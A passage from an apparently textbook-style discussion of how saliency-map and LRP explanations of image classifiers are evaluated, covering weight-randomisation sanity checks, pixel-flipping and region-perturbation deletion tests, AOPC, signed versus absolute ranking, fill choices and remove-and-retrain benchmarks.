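Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs neither boxes nor grids. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change a heatmap that explains the network. The main version of the test starts at the output and randomises one layer after another until every layer is random, comparing the heatmap with the original at each step. Another version randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

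Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed as the network's weights were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of this result to a bug in the original code, but when they corrected the test and randomised the last layer, the map still stayed the same. Adebayo and colleagues observed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like these maps.

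"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested gradient times input rather than LRP, but the result should carry over to LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases. After many layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The learned part of the heatmap was therefore largely in the signs, shown as red or blue, while the recognisable shape came from the image. A plot of absolute values keeps that shape but discards the signs, which could have told a reader about the class.

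Sixt and colleagues ran the test on other LRP rules. The heatmaps of the converging rules stayed nearly identical to the originals even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed all the signs in a z-plus heatmap, as the theory predicts when the score becomes negative. Sixt and colleagues counted a reversed heatmap as the same as the original.

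Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's inventors, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agreed that explanations should depend on the weights, but denied that the amount an explanation changes under randomisation measures its quality. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation, but they clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and a related method in a test that blurred the highlighted regions and tracked the network's output.

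One reason is that noise scores very well. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2} ,$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produced random dots, the covariance would be about zero, and so would the similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that, with the average brightness of the patches fixed and negative covariance ruled out, no method can score better than this. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an unearned advantage. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises a similar suspicion, that randomising the weights makes the network less smooth and so adds noise to the gradients.

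Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure. The network can be seen as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper layers that the test randomises. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no $g$ can respond to it, and its relevance should be low before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a flagstick kept their relevance. They add that channels with large activations will probably contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising one layer may not alter the output much. The class scores of a ResNet-34 remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

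These arguments show that the test can't rank methods, since a similarity of 0.3 is no better than one of 0.5 if the difference is noise. But they explain only why some pixels stay irrelevant, not why the remaining pixels should keep the same signs. Changing the weight −4 to −1 in the network at the start of this section makes the score 8. Removing $x_1$ now lowers the score to 6, so $x_1$ counts in favour of the class, where before it counted against it. The rescaled z-plus heatmap is the same as before, with one third of the relevance on $x_1$ and two thirds on $x_2$.

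The reply also doesn't undermine Sixt's evidence on class-insensitivity, because comparing the heatmaps of two classes requires no randomised weights and noise can't produce a similarity close to 1. The noise argument does weaken the inference that LRP-0 must be informative about the class because its maps for two classes look different.

A method's test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label, so networks trained on different objects in the same images should have visibly different heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed these tests. Part of Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure therefore came from using photographs with a single prominent object, where heatmaps for a trained and a random network almost inevitably highlight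 the same thing.

The original randomisation test is still in use, sometimes to draw conclusions it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomisation changed a new model's heatmaps considerably and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but a heatmap of random dots would also have passed the test.

### Heatmaps as pictures of the input

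Z-plus heatmaps hardly depend on the class, yet they look sensible, and removing their red regions changes the output. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that this is because the maps reproduce the parts of the input that the network uses rather than scoring pixels.

In a single hidden layer, a ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input $x$. If the weight vectors are random and equally likely to point in any direction, then in the sum over active neurons, the components along $x$ accumulate while those at right angles to it cancel. With enough neurons, the sum points in the direction of $x$, so a map made from it looks like the image. An ordinary gradient gives some active neurons negative factors, which reverse their vectors, so the components along $x$ no longer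 all add up. The z-plus rule and Guided Backpropagation both filter out negative terms, and Zheng and colleagues prove that with such a filter the map approaches the input.

For deeper networks, they prove that if a map already resembles a hidden layer's activations, passing it through the layer below makes it resemble the input more closely. The proof assumes that the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, which is nearly true of random networks but less so of trained ones. In their measurements on VGG16, heatmaps from the random network matched the input better than those from the trained network. In the trained network's heatmaps, the background faded and mainly the object's edges remained, which they attribute to the higher layers not responding to the background.

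Zheng and colleagues regard their theory as more accurate than its predecessors. It also covers Guided Backpropagation, which falls outside the rank-1 theorem because it isn't a product of non-negative matrices. Their experiments against the earlier theories are less decisive. To challenge the theorem, they set most of the upper weights to zero, leaving only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. But matrices that are almost entirely zero are likely to have empty columns or columns at right angles, and the theorem excludes both.

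In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% above zero. When they started from the higher layers, the two heatmaps were the same. They present this as evidence against Binder's explanation, in which large activations keep their influence. For the z-plus rule, the result is also expected from rank-1 convergence, because the starting vector no longer matters. The proof for the z-plus rule also has a gap, because it treats the normalisation as one constant that disappears when the map is rescaled, whereas the rule normalises each neuron separately.

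On their view, the sign of a value in such a map has no meaning of its own, which is a problem for the positive-evidence interpretation. Zheng and colleagues say that negative scores represent the same important input information as positive ones. They suggest feeding the heatmap back into the network as an image to see whether it contains enough information to reproduce the original output. With Guided Backpropagation maps and a small residual network, the outputs fell into two groups. The network classified images correctly more often when their maps reproduced the original output well.

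Even "information the network uses" may overstate what the heatmap shows. Zheng's own theorem implies that a random network's map looks like the input, although that network has learned nothing to base a decision on. The map can still show which parts of the image reach the active neurons in the upper layers. Removing those parts disturbs nearly everything the upper layers compute, so it will usually change the scores of both the named class and its rivals. A z-plus heatmap can therefore do well on a test that deletes its red pixels and tracks only one class score, even if those pixels have no particular connection to that class.

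## Removing pixels in order of relevance

A deletion test compares a heatmap with what the network does on altered images. The experimenter removes the pixels with the most relevance and watches the class score. For one image and one class, the procedure is:

1. Compute the heatmap once, from the original image.
2. Rank the pixels, or small regions of pixels, from the highest relevance to the lowest.
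3. Replace the top-ranked pixel or region with a fill, such as grey or noise.
4. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
5. Leave the replacement in place and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next pixel or region in the ranking.

The result is a curve of the class score against the number of replacements. Experimenters average these curves over many images, then repeat the test, replacing pixels in random order. Replacing any pixels in a photograph of a cat will usually lower the cat score, so a falling curve is informative only if it falls faster than the random one.

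Because the replacements accumulate, the effect of removing the tenth region depends on the nine already removed. The curve therefore evaluates the whole ranking and doesn't show the effect of removing each region by itself. It also depends on the values that replace the removed pixels.

### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues called their version pixel flipping and tried it on MNIST digits. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black or white, with values of 1 and −1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Their ReLU network had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons and classified 99.2% of digits correctly. They had added 10% black and white specks to its training images, so digits with a few flipped pixels were somewhat like the images it was trained on.

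They used the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set and flipped four different groups of pixels, each of which tests a separate prediction:

| Pixels flipped first | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance for the true class | True class falls fast | Fell sharply |
| The same, but only blank background pixels | True class falls fast | Fell fast |
| Relevance closest to zero | True class hardly changes | Fell very slowly |
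| Most negative relevance for a wrong class | Wrong class rises | 3 became 8 for part of the range; 4 rose only moderately as 9 |

The contrast between the first and third rows is the best evidence. If flipping any pixel affected the prediction about equally, flipping the pixels with near-zero relevance would have lowered it as quickly as flipping the red ones. The blank pixels in the second row are the missing strokes discussed earlier.

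Flipping pixels to turn one digit into another gave mixed results. When Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of a 3 that had negative relevance for "8", the network recognised an 8, but only over an intermediate range of flips. The same procedure on a 4, with "9" as the target, produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, which was not clearly a 9. In both cases the prediction for the true class fell sharply. Negative relevance for the wrong class was therefore more useful for finding pixels that supported the true class than for finding changes that would produce the wrong one.

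They repeated the high-relevance and near-zero tests on all ten digits, comparing the prediction for the true class with the highest prediction among the wrong classes. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels eventually gave a wrong class the highest prediction. They also flipped 1% of the pixels at a time in individual images until the predicted class changed. Two images of the same digit could end up as different classes, so the nearest alternative to a 7 evidently depends on how someone wrote that 7.

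LRP-0 was the rule behind these heatmaps, and this helps to explain the good results. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives pixel $p$ the relevance $R_p = x_p\,\partial S/\partial x_p$. A flip changes the pixel's value by $-2x_p$. If the gradient stays constant over that change, the score falls by

$$2x_p\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = 2R_p .$$

Ranking the pixels by relevance is therefore the same as ranking them by the fall that the gradient predicts for a flip. The experiment supports the positive-evidence interpretation for LRP-0 with this replacement, but it would have supported gradient times input equally well. The match also depends on the replacement, because changing $x_p$ to $m$ gives a predicted fall of $(x_p - m)\,\partial S/\partial x_p$, which is proportional to the relevance across pixels only in special cases, such as $m = 0$ or a flip.

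Bach and colleagues described the analysis as semi-quantitative and admitted that digits give their method a mild advantage. A classifier can learn to recognize digits well, and what it learns probably resembles what people look for. Photographs are harder to classify, and they have no obvious equivalent of flipping a pixel.

### From pixels to regions

Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs by replacing small regions instead of single pixels, and called it region perturbation. A heatmap provides an ordered list of locations $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_L$ with the most relevant first, an order abbreviated to MoRF. Starting from the original image $x^{(0)}$, each step replaces the neighbourhood of the next location:

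$$x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)},\, r_k\big) .$$

They summarise the curve with the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big) \right\rangle .$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the class, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero. A large AOPC means the output fell early and stayed low.

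In their experiments, they replaced 100 non-overlapping 9 × 9 squares, one after another, with random values drawn from a uniform distribution. Each square covered 0.157% of the image, so the 100 squares covered 15.7%. They repeated the process 10 times to reduce the influence of any particular draw. They considered a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the output, so they did not want a fill that removed only one kind of information.

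The pixel-removal experiments used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Each heatmap explained the network's predicted class, whether or not it was correct. The heatmaps were produced with three versions of LRP (LRP-epsilon with stabilisers of 0.01 and 100, and LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1), the size of the gradient, and deconvolution. Deconvolution is an older method that sends a signal back through the network and discards negative values at every ReLU.

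LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with LRP-epsilon slightly ahead of LRP-alpha-beta. Deconvolution came next and clearly beat random order. The gradient maps did worst, and on SUN397, removing the squares with the largest gradients damaged the prediction less than removing squares at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, the gradient maps were better than random, at least in the early steps.

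Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs differed more from its training images, and its gradients on them reflected local variations in a poorly trained part of the function. They also found that all methods had a smaller advantage over random order on the scene datasets than on ImageNet. Evidence is spread across almost all of a cluttered scene, so removing random squares also removes some of it.

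The LRP maps in this comparison kept the sign of each score, whereas the gradient and deconvolution maps recorded only its size. This favours LRP, which could place regions that counted against the class at the end of the removal order, while the other two methods couldn't distinguish those regions from ones that supported it. The paper doesn't discuss this advantage. Some of LRP's lead may come from keeping the sign and some from putting relevance in better places, and the AOPC values don't separate the two effects.

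An AOPC depends on the network as well as the heatmap. When Samek and colleagues measured it at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10, it tended to rise as the network's performance improved. They saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labelled images. Because of this dependence, however, AOPCs from different networks can't be used to compare explanations.

### Keeping the sign or ranking by absolute value

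A score with three terms shows how the order affects the test:

$$S = 3a + b - 2c .$$

With all inputs equal to 1, the score is 2, and LRP-0 assigns relevances of 3, 1 and −2. These are the exact removal effects if removing an input means setting it to zero. There are several ways to go through the inputs:

| Order | Inputs removed | Scores | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, most relevant first | $a$, $b$, $c$ | 2, −1, −2, 0 | 2.25 |
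| Absolute value, largest first | $a$, $c$, $b$ | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| Signed, least relevant first | $c$, $b$, $a$ | 2, 4, 3, 0 | −0.25 |
| Average over all orders | | 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 1 |

In the signed order, the falls from the original score are 0, 3, 4 and 2, which average 2.25. Ranking by absolute value moves $c$ to second place because 2 is larger than 1. Removing $c$ then raises the score from −1 to 1, and the AOPC drops to 1.5. The absolute order therefore gives a correct heatmap a lower AOPC because the heatmap contains evidence against the class.

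For any score that is a sum of separate contributions, we can write the AOPC as a weighted sum. If $R_k$ is the contribution of the input removed at step $k$, the total fall after $k$ steps is $R_1 + \cdots + R_k$, and adding up these falls gives

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L} (L+1-k)\, R_k .$$

The first contribution counts $L$ times and the last counts once. In the example, the signed order gives (3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2))/4 = 2.25. Swapping two adjacent contributions so that the larger comes first raises the AOPC by their difference divided by $L+1$. The order with the highest AOPC therefore runs from the most positive contribution to the most negative.

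Taking absolute values removes exactly the information that the positive-evidence interpretation is about. Suppose that three methods produce these heatmaps for the same score:

| Relevance of $a$, $b$, $c$ | AOPC, signed order | AOPC, absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −2 (correct) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 (everything red) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −3, −1, 2 (every sign reversed) | −0.25 | 1.5 |

Ordering pixels by absolute relevance can't distinguish the correct heatmap from one with every sign reversed. A z-plus heatmap of a positive score has no negative relevance, so its signed and absolute orders are the same and switching to absolute values doesn't change its test result. LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon, however, can do worse under the absolute order because they correctly assign negative relevance to some pixels.

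An unsigned ranking can do worse than random order even when every magnitude is correct. If the weight of $c$ were −4, the absolute order would remove $c$ first. The scores would be 0, 4, 1 and 0, and the AOPC would be −1.25, compared with 0 for random order. Ignoring the sign may have contributed to the gradient maps' poor result on SUN397, but it can't explain why the same maps did better on MIT Places.

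Ranking pixels by absolute value is reasonable when the question is which pixels matter at all, because a pixel that strongly opposes the class also matters to the network, and a sensitivity map has no signs. But an evaluator who ranks by magnitude should also measure the magnitude of the change in the score. Removing a pixel that opposes the class should raise the score, so measuring only the fall would penalize a method for correctly identifying that pixel.

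Recent papers differ on this choice, and readers could easily miss which one a paper made. Sarpong and Commey, in a general account of attribution methods, describe the usual perturbation test as removing the top features "by attribution magnitude". Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, sum the colour channels and rank pixels by the absolute value of the sum. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives LRP-alpha-beta from a two-player game, reports results from a metric labelled "pixel_flipping_abs". LRP rules did best at pixel flipping on both of its convolutional networks, with LRP-epsilon best on VGG-16 and LRP-gamma best on ResNet-50. If the label is accurate, these results show that the highlighted pixels affected the score, but not that red pixels raised it.

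Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, chose differently. They used Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, and switched off its option to take absolute values for pixel flipping. But they applied absolute values to some heatmaps before the evaluation. For LRP-gamma and several other methods, they decided this separately for each network and layer, according to which configuration did best on 50 validation images. They then replaced 112 pixels at a time with the image mean and computed the area under the curve of the fall in the class score, so higher values are better. Some of their results after replacing 20% of the pixels were:

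| Method | VGG16, order | VGG16, area | ResNet18, order | ResNet18, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | signed | 2.302 | signed | 1.757 |
| LRP-gamma, first layer | signed | 1.918 | absolute | 1.737 |
| Integrated Gradients | absolute | 1.851 | absolute | 1.226 |
| Random | | 1.585 | | 1.067 |
| Feature Ablation | absolute | 1.250 | signed | 1.388 |
| Occlusion | absolute | 1.217 | signed | 1.030 |

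LRP-gamma beat random order on both networks, but only the VGG16 result is evidence about the signs. Its lead on VGG16 was small over the first 5% of pixels, the reddest in the heatmap, at 0.218 to 0.203. On ResNet18, the better-performing configuration ignored the signs. If it performed better because of pixel flipping, removing some pixels with strongly negative relevance must have reduced support for the class. It may instead have performed better on localisation, the other criterion for choosing configurations.

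Occlusion came last in the table, below even random order. This is surprising because the method directly measures how much the output falls when each patch of the image is covered. A likely reason is that random order scatters grey dots over the whole picture, whereas occlusion's ranking removes compact blocks and leaves the rest intact. Fine-grained damage everywhere can hurt a network more than the loss of a few whole patches. Samek and colleagues' random baseline was fairer in this respect because it used 9 × 9 squares like the other orders.

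Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied LRP to a network that classifies recordings of brain activity by whether a person moved, or imagined moving, the left or the right fist. The sign of the network's single output gives the decision. Removing evidence for a negative decision raises this output, so the standard AOPC would score a correct heatmap as a failure. The researchers therefore multiplied each recording's sum of falls in output by the sign of the original output. They also ranked the channels by relevance multiplied by the same sign, so that the test removed the evidence for the decision first, whichever decision it was.

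For heatmaps averaged over many recordings, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues instead ranked channels by absolute relevance. They had found that separately trained copies of a network could produce almost identical patterns with opposite signs, so they interpreted only the magnitude of the averaged maps. Their two ranking procedures test different claims about a heatmap, and a good result from ranking by absolute relevance would not support reading red as evidence.

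### Removing the least relevant first, and putting pixels back

The reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), tests the bottom of the ranking. With signed relevance, the pixels that count against the class go first, so the score should rise before it falls, as it does from 2 to 4 in the three-term example. With absolute relevance, pixels with relevance near zero go first, and the score should barely change. Bach and colleagues ran this second kind of test when they flipped pixels with near-zero relevance. LeRF curves in two papers can therefore have different expected shapes, a hump for signed relevance and a plateau for absolute relevance.

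If the inputs' contributions add, a LeRF curve gives no information beyond the curve for the reverse order. Removing the first $k$ inputs in one order leaves those that the reverse order removes first, so the AOPC values for the two orders add up to the total fall when all inputs are removed. In the example, 2.25 and −0.25 add up to 2. LeRF is informative about real networks because pixels interact.

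An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly. With the same fill, an insertion curve is a LeRF curve read backwards, since both tests pass through the same images, which contain only the top-ranked pixels. In the three-term example, insertion gives 0, 3, 4 and 2. The two tests differ if they use different fills. They also differ if the experimenter stops after a small part of the image, because they start at opposite ends.

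Redundancy affects deletion and insertion differently. Each of the two scores in the table depends on two pixels, and a third pixel, $x_3$, has no effect. In the upper half, either of the first two pixels is nearly enough for the full score, while in the lower half both are needed.

| Score | Order | During deletion | During insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 2.9) | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3, 2.9, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3 |
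| | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 3, 2.9, 2.9, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1) | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

A heatmap that misses the second of two interchangeable pixels scores poorly in the deletion test, with an AOPC of 0.8 instead of 1.53, but the insertion test doesn't detect the omission. LRP can produce such a heatmap if max-pooling gives the stronger input all the relevance, because the second pixel, $x_2$, then ties with the useless pixel at zero. When the network needs both pixels together, only insertion detects that the heatmap ranked the second one too low, because deleting either pixel is enough to lower the classifier's score.

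Sarpong and Commey call the corresponding measures at a single cutoff in the ranking comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only the top features are kept. In the three-term example, removing $a$ lowers the score by 3, while keeping only $a$ raises it by 1. If we keep the top two inputs by signed relevance, $a$ and $b$, the score is 4. If we keep the top two by absolute value, $a$ and $c$, the score is 1. A low sufficiency value normally counts as a good result, so the choice between signed and absolute order matters as much here as it does for deletion.

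Researchers often combine the two ends of the ranking in one number. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a model to rank image regions by importance, reports the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Kakati and Puhan compare the areas for MoRF and LeRF. Such a difference is higher when the ranking is right at both ends, but it can hide which end produced the result. If pixels are ranked by absolute relevance, it also measures only whether important pixels come before unimportant ones, so a heatmap with all its signs reversed gets the same result.

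### Good averages and individual red regions

Removing pixels in signed order still doesn't fully test the positive-evidence interpretation, because the AOPC depends only on the order of the relevances. Adding 10 to every value in a heatmap doesn't change it. In the three-term example, this turns relevances of 3, 1 and −2 into 13, 11 and 8. The AOPC is still 2.25, but every input is now red, including the one that lowered the score. Multiplying the values by 100 or taking their cube roots doesn't change the AOPC either, so it doesn't confirm the size of any relevance.

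The full curve contains a little more information about the sign of the relevance. If contributions add and the heatmap has the right signs, a MoRF curve falls while the removed pixels have positive relevance and turns upwards where the relevance crosses zero. In the example, the lowest score, −2, comes after the second removal, just before the input with negative relevance is removed. A plot could mark the zero crossing to show whether the curve turns nearby. Samek and colleagues' experiments may not have shown a turning point because they replaced less than a sixth of each image. In a deep network, the curve can also turn away from the zero crossing because earlier removals change the effects of later ones.

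A heatmap can have a high AOPC even when many of its regions have the wrong sign. Suppose a heatmap marks 100 regions in red. If each contributes 0.1 to an additive score, the AOPC after removing all of them is 5. If one region in ten contributes −0.1 instead, and these regions are spread evenly through the order, the AOPC is still about 4. An evaluator would call this a good heatmap, but any particular red region has a one in ten chance of being evidence against the class.

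Averaging over images hides variation too. In the study of brain recordings, the mean AOPC over 596 test samples was 0.804 for LRP, 0.340 for gradient times input and 0.052 for random order. The standard deviation for LRP was 0.860, larger than its mean. The standard error of that mean is only about 0.035, so LRP was clearly better than random order on average. But if the individual values followed a normal distribution, about one recording in six would have had a negative AOPC, meaning that removing the supposed evidence for the decision strengthened it. The true distribution may be skewed and the share smaller. The result also comes from one network, the best of five training runs.

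These limits are acceptable when choosing an explanation method for a particular network. A method whose rankings beat random order on thousands of images is a better choice than one whose rankings don't. But an auditor examining a red watermark in one photograph needs to know the effect of removing that watermark, and a benchmark average gives at most a rough estimate of it.

### Scores, probabilities and accuracy

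The quantity on the vertical axis of the curve can be a class score, a probability, or the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. Suppose that the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 12 and 2, and that each of two removals lowers the cat score by 5 without affecting the dog score:

| Regions removed | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 0.99995 |
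| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |

Removing two regions that contributed equally to the class score can lower the probability by less than 0.01 for the first region and almost 0.5 for the second, because softmax is nearly flat when one class is far ahead. A deletion curve of probabilities therefore mostly shows when the leading class loses its lead, and a heatmap gains little by ranking strong evidence first. *Playing the Network Backward* uses raw class scores to avoid this saturation, and Zimmermann and Loho also measure the fall in the class score.

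LRP usually divides the raw score, so the raw score is also the natural quantity for testing whether positive relevance raised the class score. But a curve of one raw score, like Gu's patch test, can't separate evidence for the class from content that raises other classes' scores just as much. A few images with unusually large scores can also heavily influence an average of raw scores, whereas no image can lose more than 1 in probability. Samek and colleagues define $f$ as a positive number that indicates the classifier's certainty, which fits a probability better than a raw score, since a raw score can be negative.

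*Learn to Rank* also measures top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the true class has the highest score, while removing the most or the least relevant regions. Accuracy shows whether the classifier still picks the true class, but it changes only when another class overtakes the true one. If a removal reduces the true class's lead over the next class from 10 to 0.1, accuracy stays the same.

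Bach and colleagues plotted both the softmax output and the score before softmax for individual digits, and tracked the predictions for rival classes as well as the true one. Later experimenters who report only the AOPC of a single class score lose some of this information. The network computes every class score on each run, so experimenters can record them all without extra runs and calculate the margin over any rival at every step. If the margin falls along with the score, the removed pixels favoured the named class over that rival, but if only the score falls, they supported both classes.

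## What to put in place of removed pixels

A network needs a value for every pixel, so a deletion test has to replace a region with a fill. The test measures the fall in the class score, $S(x) - S(x')$, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the image with the fill. This difference combines the effects of losing the original content and adding the fill. If the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, training hasn't determined how the network should respond to it, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A steep deletion curve would then show only that replacing the highlighted pixels is an effective way to damage the image.

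*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) raises this objection to pixel flipping and warns that the problem can make comparisons between explanation methods misleading. In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues still called it a major concern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*.

Comparing the curve with one for random removal doesn't answer the objection, because the disturbance to the network cancels only if every pattern of removal disturbs it equally. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random noise to a pixel-flipping comparison on VGG-16 and found that the score fell both because information was lost and because the remaining pixels were isolated. Scattered removals can therefore lower the score more than compact ones, as in the comparison of Occlusion with random order, even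 if neither ranking identifies any evidence.

### Three faults

The objection covers three faults, which can bias the result in different directions.

First, a network may misclassify altered images simply because they are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class had survived, but the original network could not use it.

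A fill can also be evidence for some class. A photograph covered in grey squares looks a little like a checkerboard, which is one of the ImageNet classes. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff credit Jain and colleagues with showing in 2022 that simple fills can push a network towards particular classes, an effect called missingness bias. Fills cut from other photographs can bring in parts of other objects. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 3 and 1, and a fill containing a dog's ear raises the dog score by 3. The cat score is unchanged, but the probability of a cat falls from 0.71 to 0.12. The fill would therefore have a large effect on a deletion curve of probabilities but none on a curve of raw scores. A fill that resembles tabby fur would cause the opposite error, making the region look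 less important than it is.

Finally, the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a heatmap marks exactly the pixels of a cat, replacing them with grey leaves a grey patch in the shape of a cat. A network that responds to silhouettes may still give "cat" a high score, and the test will then undervalue an accurate heatmap.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar inputs with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The altered test images then resemble the images the network was trained on. If the highest-ranked pixels are the informative ones, the new network should be less accurate than one trained and tested after random removal.

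The procedure takes a great deal of computation. With 18 ranking methods, three datasets, five levels of removal and five training runs for each combination, the experiment required 1,350 trainings of ResNet-50. The basic methods did no better than random removal. These were Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the actual one. Only two kinds of heatmap clearly did better. Both combined the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. The experiment did not include LRP, and Hooker and colleagues caution against treating the methods they tested as representative of others.

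The main objection to ROAR is that it tests the data and a new network, whereas the heatmap explains the old one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their demonstration with artificial data shows why this may not settle the matter. Each data point has 16 features,

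$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random and the label is the sign of $z$. Only four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features carry any signal, but the noise $\eta$ affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without signal first. A fixed linear model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until the informative features began to go. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking.

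But those 12 features are suppressors, like the brightness of the wall in the earlier example. A least-squares model uses them to estimate and subtract the noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as large as the signal. The fixed model depended on them, so removing them was bound to reduce its accuracy. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR correctly identified which features carried the signal. The fixed-model test correctly identified which features the model used, and the positive-evidence interpretation is about that fixed model.

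ROAR is also poorly suited to signed heatmaps. For Bach and colleagues' classifier, an aeroplane's tail counted against "aeroplane", so a correct heatmap would have the tail removed last. A new network could easily learn to recognise aeroplanes by their tails, which would keep accuracy high and give the heatmap a bad score. The two successful kinds of heatmap both discard the sign, which may have helped them.

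### Hiding the mask

Retraining makes leakage through the mask worse, because the new network can learn what the masks look like. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the class is whether an object is on the left or right of the image. A sensible heatmap marks the object, so the fill is always on the side where the object was, and a retrained network can predict the class from the fill's position.

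They express the problem in terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x') .$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third measures how much the fill hides it.

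In the left-and-right example, suppose that both sides are equally common and the heatmap is perfect. The second term is then one bit, because the mask identifies the class. The remaining pixels add nothing, so the first term is zero. With a constant grey fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is also zero. The altered images therefore carry one bit about the class, and a network can classify them with 100% accuracy even though every object has been removed. If the fill were indistinguishable from the background, the third term would be one bit and would cancel the second. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, the correct result for images without the objects.

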